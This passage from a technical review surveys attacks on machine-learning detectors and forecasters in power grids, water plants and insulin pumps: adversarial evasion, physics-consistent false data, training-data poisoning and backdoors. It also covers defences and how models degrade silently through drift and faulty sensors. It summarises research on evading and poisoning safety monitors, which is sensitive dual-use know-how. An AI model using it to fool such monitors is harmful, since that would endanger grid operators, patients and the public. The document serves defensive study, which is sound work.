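An attacker would aim to bias a forecasting model's output, since the model raises no alarms to suppress. Zografopoulos and colleagues say the likely harm is wrong schedules for power stations and reserves, but they don't measure how large the error in a load forecast could become. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because a forecast that is too low before a shortage can leave the grid without enough reserves, while one that is too high mostly wastes money.

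For electricity prices, the same report recommends forecasting a range of likely values instead of a single number. If the data fall far outside the range, the operator can review the inputs or switch to a fallback model. A narrow range will miss many genuine price spikes, but a wide one leads companies to pay for reserves they don't need. An attacker who keeps the false data inside the range would avoid this check.

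False readings are more dangerous when a model controls equipment directly. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) gives the example of a microgrid, a small local grid that can run separately from the main one, in which several trained controllers work together to keep voltage and frequency steady. Engineers may not know how the microgrid responds to every change, which is one reason to use learned control but also makes abnormal actions harder to identify.

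In Dán's proposed defence, the controllers monitor one another. Each controller uses its own observations to predict what the others will do, and adds up their departures from normal behaviour over time. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so a higher threshold delays detection.

Dán reports how often a team of trained agents won contests while under attack, with and without a defence that detects the attack and then responds. The undefended team won none. The defended team won 36%, about the same as with the best alternative defence (35%), and an idealised version of the defence raised this to 75%. Winning contests is very different from keeping a voltage steady, so these figures do not show how well the defence would protect a microgrid. Dán also considers an attacker who knows the predictions and thresholds and can stay below the alarm level on average. To do so, the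 attacker has to keep the controller's actions fairly close to normal, which should limit the damage.

### Medical monitors with built-in rules

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and automatically adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) studied safety monitors for these devices in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The monitors check each command to the pump and can block those likely to cause dangerously high or low glucose. The researchers tested them only in simulation, using 20 patient profiles and 8,800 runs on each of two simulators.

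Researchers tested the monitors with random sensor noise and with deliberate changes to both the sensor readings and the pump commands. In one example, a tiny change turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with nearly 100% confidence. The researchers assumed, without testing this, that other checks would miss changes this small.

Their defence was to add medical knowledge during training. They wrote twelve rules for unsafe commands. One of them, for example, marks a command as unsafe if glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre and the pump doesn't stop delivering insulin. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing with the rules:

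total loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − R|.

Here y is the monitor's answer, R is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight given to the rules. The finished monitor is still a neural network, so its answer can differ from the rules when the data strongly support a different one.

The researchers counted how often an altered input changed the monitor's answer. With the added penalty, this happened up to 54% less often on average under deliberate attack, and up to 22% less often with random noise. Even without the penalty, attackers who could only query the monitor and train a copy of it did much less damage than those with full access.

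Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. Their F1 scores on unaltered data support this for a simple network but not for the LSTM:

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

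The LSTM's score fell by 0.07 on one simulator and 0.05 on the other. This may be acceptable for a monitor that is harder to mislead, provided that the drop does not come from missed hazards, which are usually much worse for a patient than false alarms.

### Attacks that respect the physics of the grid

The 2026 benchmark measured how much difference the laws of physics make to an attacker. Islam and Shihavuddin tested six conventional kinds of detector and two that run on a simulated quantum computer, using recordings from a power-system testbed, data from a laboratory gas pipeline, and their two simulated grids. Their main score is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and normal readings. On the simulated grids, where half the examples were attacks, a detector that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. The best detectors scored 0.99 or more before the researchers tried to mislead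 them.

Small changes made without regard to the physics lowered every accurate detector's score to between 0.28 and 0.33. Random noise of the same size left scores between 0.35 and 0.91, so for some detectors most of the damage came from how the attack chose the changes rather than from their size. But the ordinary residual test flagged every altered example, as well as the random noise, so an operator who already runs it would have caught the attack. The test also raises false alarms on just over 1% of normal readings, or about one a day if the grid reports every 15 minutes.

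The researchers then gave the attacker a model of the grid, so that the false readings obeyed the power-flow equations. The residual test flagged these readings no more often than unaltered ones. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker cut a neural network's score to 0.30 on both grids, and one of the quantum detectors scored slightly lower. These two detectors scored 0.37 to 0.59 on random changes that also obeyed the physics, so they were already sensitive to small shifts in the state of the grid.

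Requiring the false readings to obey the laws of physics weakened attacks more when the attacker had to prepare them on a different model from the one being attacked. Attacks prepared on a neural network lost most of their effect on detectors built from decision trees. They kept between a fifth and a third of their effect at the smaller of two attack sizes and stopped working at the larger. On the 118-bus grid, attacks prepared on one tree-based model still worked on others. The researchers' full-knowledge attacks can't be used on trees, so the trees may have done better partly because they faced an easier test.

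The same attack can flood operators with false alarms or leave a detector almost silent. Using the testbed recordings, Islam and Shihavuddin set four detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of normal readings. They then applied an attack they had prepared on another model, without regard to the physics. Three of the detectors began to flag 92–94% of normal readings, while the fourth almost stopped raising alarms and caught only 1% of attacks. When the researchers allowed 5% false alarms, all four flooded the operator with alarms. Staff would at least notice a flood, though they might have to switch the detector off. The scores also depend heavily on how researchers divide their data for testing, a problem for laboratory evidence more generally.

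### Adversarial training and changing defences

In adversarial training, one of the most common defences for image classifiers, developers add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to classify them. Erba and colleagues explain that this doesn't suit a detector trained only on normal operation, because its developers have no examples of attacks to alter. To use adversarial training, a plant would need a detector trained on both normal and attack data.

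In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) created 112,480 altered examples from SWaT's recorded attacks, combined them with 410,400 normal ones, and trained several models built from decision trees. They report 95% accuracy on the original attack recordings, which they had not used directly in training.

A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88% accuracy, because 88% of the test data was normal. A detector with 95% accuracy could still miss about 42% of the attack data if all its errors were missed attacks. The altered training examples also came from the same attacks the researchers used for testing. The 95% accuracy does not measure resistance to evasion, because the test data contained the original attacks.

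Islam and Shihavuddin tested adversarially trained models against new attacks, using the testbed recordings. One round of adversarial training lowered a neural network's score under attack by 0.25 and barely changed that of a quantum detector. A more intensive version, which used altered examples throughout training, raised the quantum detector's score by 0.34. But in 8 of 10 runs, the quantum detector was hard to mislead only because it gave almost the same answer to every input, even without an attack. The same happened to the neural network in all 10 runs.

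Another proposed defence, adding random noise to the inputs during training and use, raised the quantum detector's score under attack by 0.09. Most of the gain came from better performance on unaltered data, and the detector still did worse than one that labelled everything an attack. The detectors in these tests were weak from the start, scoring not far from random guessing, so the same defences might work better on more accurate ones.

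Zografopoulos and colleagues see a broader problem with adversarial training. It prepares a model for the kinds of attack its developers thought of, and the model then stays the same. Grid monitoring runs for years, so a patient attacker has time to study the detector and the grid and adapt to them.

They recommend moving target defence, in which the operator keeps changing something the attacker needs to know. The operator could slightly alter the electrical properties of some lines, so that false readings based on the old grid model no longer fit and the residual test can detect them. It could also run several different detectors and take a majority vote, since readings that mislead one may not mislead the others. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, combining the two methods requires fewer detectors, less adversarial training and only small changes to the lines. Altering the lines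 still has an operating cost, because it can move power away from the cheapest routes, and the utility would have to test and maintain every detector.

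## What happens when training data or a supplied model is corrupted?

If false readings enter a model's training data, the model can go on giving wrong answers until someone replaces it, even if every later reading is true. False readings sent to a model that is already running do harm only while they keep arriving.

Detectors that learn only from normal operation are especially vulnerable to corrupted training data. They have no separate description of an attack or a fault, and judge each new reading by how closely it resembles the training data. If a fault is left in that data, the detector learns to accept it as normal.

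### Ordinary ways for bad data to get in

Training data can be corrupted without an intruder. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that engineers assemble training sets from historian exports, alarm logs and operators' notes, and that errors can enter at each step. An unlabelled fault stays in the set. If the alarm log uses local time and the historian uses universal time, an engineer may cut out the wrong hour and keep the faulty one. Someone merging two exports may add a test period to the normal archive. Software that prepares the data can distort stored values, and an intruder in the historian could alter them without changing the number of records.

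Even if an attack log is accurate, using it to clean training data can leave disturbed readings behind, because an attack's effects can outlast the attack itself. One SWaT attack was logged as lasting twelve minutes, but its effects lasted nearly two hours. An engineer who removed only the logged twelve minutes would leave over an hour and a half of disturbed readings in the training data, or about 1% of a week's recording.

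### Eleven detectors on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues tested how much damage such amounts can do. They used 449,919 SWaT records, 12% of them from attacks, and trained eleven detectors on normal records only. Ten of the eleven drew on the same clean pool of about 277,000 records, or 77 hours at one record per second, although five of those ten trained on a random sample of 50,000 to save computing time. The researchers then contaminated it in three ways:

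- **Random injection** added randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** added the attack records closest to the average of the normal data.
- **Feature noise** added small random errors to some of the normal records.

They set the amount of contaminated data at 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean set's size and ran every combination three times. At 1%, random injection added about 46 minutes of attack records. The assumed attacker knew the detector's general design but had access only to the training data. The researchers chose each alarm threshold on clean, labelled data and measured the results on separate clean data.

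| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean missed-detection rate | Largest loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | How well a network with memory reproduces a sequence of 30 readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How isolated a record is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | The spread of angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
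| Autoencoder | How well a network reproduces a single record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
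| Clusters (CBLOF) | Distance from large groups of records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre calculated without extreme records | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data declined the most. With 1% random injection, LSTM-AE's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.44, LOF's fell to 0.40 and ABOD's to 0.31. At their worst, LOF, ABOD and KNN scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a detector that raised an alarm on every record, which would score about 0.22 on the same test. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10% random injection.

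PCA, SVM, HBOS and isolation forest never fell below 0.73. Isolation forest's stability is less impressive than it looks, because it missed 42% of the attack records even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and SVM the best compromise. Both are fairly accurate on clean data and quick to train. PCA took 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for LSTM-AE.

### Why local methods broke

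KNN, LOF and ABOD compare a record with a few of its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a handful of bad records can change the result. Suppose a detector learns from 10,000 tank levels close to 500 millimetres. A reading of 900 is then about 400 millimetres from its fifth-nearest neighbour and sets off an alarm. If 100 readings of 900 get into the training data, that distance drops to zero and a reading of 900 no longer sets off an alarm.

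The average of all 10,100 readings moves only from 500 to 504, so the reading of 900 would still be far away for a detector that measures distance from the average. PCA and the other stable methods are more complicated, but they also summarise the whole training set, and a small share of bad records has little influence on the summary. Each tree in the isolation forest was built from 256 records, and at 1% contamination only two or three of those would be bad.

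The researchers' way of splitting the data may have exaggerated the collapse. For every detector except LSTM-AE, they split the records at random, so a test record could come from the same attack as an injected record and be only seconds away from it. In a real plant, a single attack overlooked in the training data would probably make a local detector miss similar attacks rather than every kind. LSTM-AE was tested more strictly, with the records kept in time order, so its scores are hard to compare with the others.

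Similarity-targeted injection did less damage than random injection at low levels, although LOF, KNN and ABOD failed badly at 10%. The researchers chose records by their distance from the overall average, which matters little to a detector that looks only at close neighbours, so the result doesn't mean that careful attackers do worse than careless ones.

Feature noise had almost no effect, but the researchers tested only one low level of random error. They did not test errors that all go in the same direction, such as those from a sensor that reads too high for weeks.

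Ozbek and colleagues list as further limits that they used one dataset, tuned some detectors much more than others and did not try attacks designed for a particular detector. They chose the final settings of the two neural networks partly for resistance to similarity-targeted injection, but both networks still lost a lot of accuracy under random injection. They also had clean, labelled data for setting the thresholds, which a plant may lack. If the historian is corrupted, the threshold may be wrong as well as the model.

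### Detectors that keep retraining

Plants change, so engineers often retrain a detector on recent data. To exclude data recorded during attacks, they may discard anything that set off an alarm, which means the detector screens its own training data.

In an early study, *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed how corrupted training data can weaken a detector. Their PCA detector monitored an internet backbone for floods of malicious traffic and retrained every week. They assumed an attacker who could see the traffic on one link and add to it. When the additions raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% during one training week, the missed-detection rate rose from 3.67% to 28%.

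A slower attack was harder to notice. In simulated traffic that grew by 5% a week, the detector was missing half of attacks after three weeks, and its screening rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. The researchers had to simulate these weeks because their real recordings changed too much from week to week for PCA to work reliably. They note that a detector has trouble telling harmless change from deliberate corruption.

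PCA did badly here but was among the most stable methods on SWaT, probably because the attackers differed. Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker added traffic to distort the specific patterns that PCA learns, while Ozbek and colleagues added records without regard to the detector. The SWaT result is therefore good evidence that PCA tolerates mistakes and crude tampering, but weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has studied the detector.

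In research on plants, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that an autoencoder retrained on new data resisted corruption for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported a less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven SWaT attacks in which someone falsifies a tank's level, assuming the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The simpler of their two methods made the detector accept the attack in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting.

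Each detector in these tests monitored only three or four signals, and the tests made the strong assumption that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. On artificial signals, large attacks often required more false data than the original training set contained. In a real plant, natural changes could undo the corruption before it was complete, or an operator could notice it.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, added a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to the false readings. They tested four attacks that forced the plant to shut down. With corrupted training data, the detector gave no warning of three attacks and warned of the fourth only just before the shutdown. But the researchers needed extra models to predict how the plant would respond, and trained them on hundreds or thousands of simulated cases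 for each attack. False readings at the wrong moment could shut the plant down too early and reveal the attempt. Recorded data don't show how a plant would react to false readings, so tests that rely on them can make corruption look easier than it is.

The same group tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** The usual threshold was a fifth of a signal's normal range. Halving it made some attacks fail and others slower. On SWaT, the researchers could lower it to a twentieth without causing false alarms, but a noisier plant might not allow this.
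- **Longer sequences.** A detector that examines more consecutive readings at once was usually harder to corrupt. Going from 1 reading to 40 lowered its F1 score on all the SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824.
- **Two detectors.** One examined short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise the alarm. On artificial signals, corrupting both took 62 batches of false data for the larger of two attacks, compared with 5 or 8 for a single detector. The original training set was the size of 10 batches.

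These defences mostly give defenders more time, which is useful if someone examines the data while the attack is still under way. Using a different kind of model also helped. A convolutional network, another type of neural network, detected the attack in all 70 tests despite false data prepared against the autoencoder. The false data still shrank the convolutional network's residual by a similar amount, so changing the model is not a complete defence.

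### Backdoors and models from outside

A corrupted detector may miss many attacks, so its owner has some chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works well until a particular input appears. An operator who tests a purchased model on ordinary plant data will probably see good results even if the model has a backdoor.

A model's supply chain begins with its data. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, points out that people may store data before anyone knows it will be used to train a model. Records in a data historian, for instance, may have been good enough for maintenance reports but never checked closely enough for training. Herpig also notes that the chain continues after delivery if a model keeps learning in use. A utility could receive a sound model and then corrupt it with its own data.

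Federated training spreads control even further, because several organisations train a shared model, each on its own data. They send only their changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. This could suit utilities that want a better load forecaster but cannot share customers' meter readings. However, corruption is harder to find because the server cannot inspect the data behind a participant's changes.

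The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes how one participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model. Such backdoors may fade as training continues, but researchers have designed some that keep working after the attacker has left. Expelling a dishonest participant may therefore not be enough, and the others may have to return to a version of the model from before that participant joined.

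The survey's examples include word prediction on phones and small internet-connected devices, which are only indirect evidence about energy systems. The physical limits that make evasion difficult on a grid might also restrict which inputs can activate a backdoor, but these examples do not test that.

The server can limit any one participant's influence by taking the median of the proposed changes instead of the average. If five utilities propose changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 to one parameter, the average is 20 and the median is 2. But a utility in a desert may have good reasons for proposing unusual changes, and taking the median would exclude those too. The median also gives little protection against a dishonest participant whose changes stay within the usual range.

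### Controls on data and retraining

**Data provenance** is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who changed it. For a tank-level reading, it might include the sensor, when it was last calibrated, the software that converted the units and the person who labelled the period as normal. The record does not reveal that a sensor is faulty, but if an engineer later finds that the sensor was faulty in March, it shows which models were trained on the March data.

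**Signed records** protect data after collection. A device near the sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, and a later check fails if anyone has altered the reading since. This would expose an intruder who rewrote the historian's archive but did not have the key. It would not stop the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' study, who controlled the sensor itself, because the device would sign the false readings. Signatures also don't correct wrong labels, so a fault that someone has marked as normal can still have a valid signature.

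A **protected reference set** is a collection of checked recordings that engineers store separately and never use for retraining. Every new version of the model has to perform well on it before use. The set must contain attacks and faults as well as normal operation. Kravchik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the corrupted detector still raised no alarms on clean, normal data, so every detector they successfully corrupted would have passed a test that used only normal recordings. Even a good set can miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the input that activates the backdoor. The set also goes out of date as equipment changes, and updating it can let bad data in.

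**Robust statistics** reduce the influence of extreme records during training. In their detector, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the usual measure of spread, which a few extreme values can distort, with one based on medians, and they chose the alarm threshold in a similar way. Corruption affected the new detector much less, and it performed about as well on clean data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports far fewer false alarms than with ordinary PCA when the training data was corrupted.

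These methods work best when most of the data is sound and the bad records stand out. If a sensor's readings rise slowly for months, none of them looks extreme, and the median rises too. Engineers can still estimate how much corruption a method will tolerate. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of false records an attacker would need against detectors such as LOF and one-class SVM. For detectors that measure distance from a continually updated average, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on how effective an attack can be, depending on how much of the data the attacker controls. A plant could use such estimates to decide how often to retrain and how much new data to accept at once.

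In **staged retraining**, a new version of the model first runs alongside the old one without raising alarms or controlling anything. Engineers compare the two versions' outputs and investigate any differences before putting the new one into use. They keep earlier versions, with their data and settings, so that they can roll back to one if something goes wrong.

Comparing each retrained model only with the previous version can miss slow corruption. Suppose the highest tank level a detector accepts rises by 2 millimetres with each weekly retraining. No single change looks alarming, but after half a year the limit has risen by 52 millimetres. A comparison with a version from six months earlier would reveal the rise, although engineers would still have to work out whether the plant itself had changed. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if someone knows roughly when the corruption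 began and has kept a version from before then.

A **component inventory** lists the parts of each model in use: its version, training datasets, software libraries, suppliers and any public model it was built on. It can also hold a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If a supplier announces that one of its models was corrupted, a utility with a good inventory can find every affected site within minutes. The inventory depends on what suppliers disclose, however, and a matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the supplier released, so it can't reveal whether the supplier trained the model on corrupted data.

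## How do models lose accuracy without anyone noticing?

A model with sound training data and an unaltered file can still become less accurate once it is in use. Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when it breaks, but a model that is losing accuracy keeps producing forecasts and alarms in the right format. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that the usual health checks, such as response times and error rates, can look normal while predictions get worse. Any such loss is called silent degradation, but the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining helps if customers have changed their habits, but makes things worse if a meter is faulty.

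### Two parts of the data

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the correct answer. For a demand forecaster, X might be the temperature and the day of the week, and Y the electricity that customers use. The probability of meeting a particular combination is

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) defines data drift, which it calls feature drift, as a change in how often each set of inputs occurs, written P(X). It defines concept drift as a change in which answers are likely for given inputs, written P(Y|X).

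Data drift lowers a model's accuracy only if the model does badly on the inputs that have become more common. Suppose a forecasting model is 1% off on ordinary days and 7% off on very cold ones. If one day in 100 is very cold, its average error is 1.06%. If ten are, the average rises to 1.6%, even though customers respond to cold as before. Concept drift usually lowers accuracy, because the relation the model learned no longer holds. It is also harder to notice, since operators need the correct answers to detect it.

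A shift in the model's outputs is a symptom of these changes rather than a separate cause. Leest and colleagues call it prediction drift, while Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call it label drift in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*.

| Cause | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | A colder spell than any in the training data | P(X) |
| Concept drift | Offices close, so demand falls on days with the same weather | P(Y\|X) |
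| Sensor ageing | A flow meter gradually under-reads | P(X) as recorded, and P(Y\|X), because each reading now stands for a different true flow |
| Process change | A new pump moves more water for the same power | P(Y\|X), and often P(X) |
| Fault in the data pipeline | Software converts units wrongly or repeats an old value | The same as sensor ageing, but often overnight |
| Hardware error | A processor multiplies two numbers wrongly | Neither; the model's calculation changes |
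| Slow deliberate change | Someone shifts readings a little at a time | The same as sensor ageing |

If the faulty sensor measures the target Y rather than the input X, only P(Y|X) changes. Operators are then comparing the model's predictions with faulty readings, so the model may look more or less accurate than it is.

### Hardware that computes wrongly

A processor or memory chip can produce a wrong number without reporting an error, because of a manufacturing defect, wear or a stray particle. The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. If a model's parameter is 0.5, stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn it into 0.50000006, 0.75 or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The smallest error is harmless, and the largest will probably produce an absurd output that somebody notices. With 0.75, the model may keep giving plausible answers that are slightly wrong.

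A flipped bit in memory or a defective processor can make a model's output wrong even when its input data have not changed, so comparing current inputs with the training data will not reveal the fault. Google and Meta have both described processors that miscalculate in their data centres, where they have many machines to compare. A water plant that runs its detector on a single server has no other machine's results to check against. Reloading the model repairs a flipped bit but not a defective processor, which will make the same mistake again.

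### A flow meter over twelve months

Suppose a meter measures the water leaving a treatment works, where the true flow averages a steady 100 litres per second. Each month the meter under-reads by another half a percentage point. Demand varies by several per cent from day to day, so no single month's change stands out, but after a year the meter reads 94 on average.

A model predicts the flow from the pumps' speed and power, and a detector raises an alarm if the reading differs from the prediction by more than 3 litres per second. The table compares a model trained once, on accurate readings, with one that engineers retrain at the end of every month on that month's readings.

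| Month | Meter reading | Residual, model never retrained | Residual, model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 96.5 | 3.5 (alarm) | 0.5 |
| 12 | 94.0 | 6.0 (alarm) | 0.5 |

The retrained model never raises an alarm, because each month it learns the latest error as normal. A demand forecasting model that learns from the same meter has the same problem. When the town uses 100, the meter reads 94 and the model predicts about 94, so the forecast looks nearly perfect. If the plant doses chlorine according to the meter, it adds 6% too little.

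An automatic controller can hide the error on the operator's screen. If a PLC adjusts the pumps to keep the reading at 100 litres per second, the screen shows 100 all year, but the true flow by the end of the year is 100 / 0.94, or about 106 litres per second. The only signs are indirect, such as pumps that use more power or a tank that fills too quickly.

When a technician recalibrates the meter, the reading returns to 100. The retrained model still predicts about 94, so the detector raises its first alarm when the meter becomes accurate again. The data historian also holds a year of low readings, which will enter the next training set unless someone works out when the error began and corrects them.

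### Demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

The best-measured case of concept drift is in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). The researchers studied the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. The model adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with a version that adjusts the weight of each effect as new demand figures arrive, and with another that also received the lockdown's start date.

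| Average error | Usual model | Adjusting model | Adjusting model with lockdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | 1.39% | 1.26% | – |
| First month of lockdown | 4.83% | 3.66% | 2.73% |
| Mid-April to early June | 3.12% | 1.89% | 1.62% |

The usual model kept overestimating demand. It had learned how Monday differs from Sunday, but under lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. Experts at the company had to correct the forecasts by hand. All these errors would probably be larger in practice, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

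The adjusting model did better when given the date of the lockdown, which let it change quickly at that point, but a slow change has no such date. A correction borrowed from another country also went out of date quickly. Italy locked down a week before France, so the researchers corrected the French model with the changes seen in Italy. This cut the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected model's error was 6.09%, almost twice the usual model's.

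Elsewhere the damage varied. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) reports that the average forecast error of Terna, Italy's grid operator, was roughly four times its normal level. In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021), the researchers deliberately left three neural networks forecasting New York's load unadjusted. The networks' errors averaged 4.5–5.3% over ten weeks, with daily peaks above 10%. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that forecast errors rose in both New York and Florida but clearly returned towards normal only in New York.

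*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) compares the forecasting errors of American electricity markets in 2020 with those in 2019 and concludes that the pandemic's overall effect was limited. Errors were larger before May and then shrank, and forecasts were more accurate in July 2020 than in July 2019. The markets probably did better than the unadjusted New York networks partly because operators could correct their forecasts as the weeks passed.

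A model's accuracy in normal times was a poor guide to how well it performed when conditions changed in 2020. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) tested three kinds of neural network with an extra year of training data, and most still did worse in 2020 than in 2019. The kind that handled the change best had fitted the 2019 data less closely. The paper suggests this may have made it less sensitive to the change.

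### Sudden and gradual change

Everyone knew about the lockdowns, and demand figures showed the forecast errors within days. When change is gradual, operators may have neither an obvious event to alert them nor such quick evidence of errors. In electricity markets, one such change built up over a longer period. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead prices in 2020, a stable year, with those in the energy crisis of 2022, and reports that the relation between prices and the factors used to predict them had changed. This comparison shows that a model from 2020 would have been out of date by 2022, but it doesn't show when its owner should have replaced it.

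Some researchers retrain models on a schedule, before they see a problem. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), researchers trained new models every month on the two datasets with at least a year of test data, so that the models could adapt to possible concept drift. A utility that installs such a model and doesn't retrain it may not get the published accuracy. But monthly retraining also hid the faulty flow meter in the example above, so it helps a model adapt to changes in customers' behaviour only if the meters are accurate.

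Published cases are a biased sample, because researchers can study only the failures that somebody noticed. Most come from demand forecasting, where forecasts can soon be checked against actual demand. If a detector slowly stops recognising leaks, there may be no record of the decline until a pipe bursts.

### PJM in Winter Storm Elliott

A change in inputs can also expose a weakness that a model already had. Just before Christmas 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, badly underestimated demand two days in a row.

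| | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% |
| 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 7.2% |

According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), its forecast combined several models trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. The cold was outside the range of those data, and the temperature fell faster than it had in at least ten years. PJM also checked for a form of concept drift, in which the same cold produces more demand than before because many households have switched to electric heating. Staff found no sign of a large enough switch. The main problem therefore seems to have been data drift, in the form of a rare combination of severe cold and a holiday that was absent from the training data.

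PJM's recent record gave no warning. The federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC report in their joint *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) that PJM's error in forecasting the daily peak exceeded its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December, presumably the 23rd. Most of the other grid operators at the centre of the storm also significantly underestimated their peaks.

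Power station failures, rather than the forecasts, were the main cause of the emergency. On the morning of 24 December, about 47,000 megawatts of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable, roughly five times the forecast error of 9,000 megawatts. An error that large still matters when so many power stations fail, because it leaves operators less time to start others. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but several operators further south had to.

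An average can hide errors like these. After the storm, the energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". For example, a forecaster that is 1.5% off on 29 days of a month and 7% off on the other two has an average error of 1.9%, well within a 3% target.

### Models that age at different rates

It would be convenient if engineers could predict a model's decline from changes in its data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether accuracy can fall even when the data show no abrupt change. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and trained four common types of model on each. For every pair of model and dataset they ran 20,000 trials. In each trial they chose a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model after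 a random delay. They measured ageing as

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average of the squared errors, t₀ is the date of training and dT is the model's age. A value of 1 means that the model is as good as new. A value of 4 means that its typical error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues found that accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs of models and datasets they tested. In some pairs the error rose gradually, and in others it jumped after a long period of good performance. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate. They conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain the decline. A likely reason is that two models can agree on familiar inputs but differ widely on slightly unfamiliar ones, so the same small drift can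 make one model less accurate without affecting the other.

In some models, the median error stayed low while the worst errors grew. A plant that checks only a monthly average would miss this. The study included no power grids or water plants, so the 91% is not an estimate for them. The study still gives operators a reason to test separately how each model ages, even when several models use the same data.

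### How operators hide a model's decline

People who use a model every day learn its faults and work around them. If a forecast is usually 3% too low, an experienced operator adds 3%. The power stations run normally, so nobody complains. If managers score only the corrected forecast, the model appears as accurate as ever. If only one operator knows the correction, the decline can suddenly become visible when that person goes on holiday. If engineers retrain the model without knowing about the correction, the operator may go on adding 3% to a forecast that is now right.

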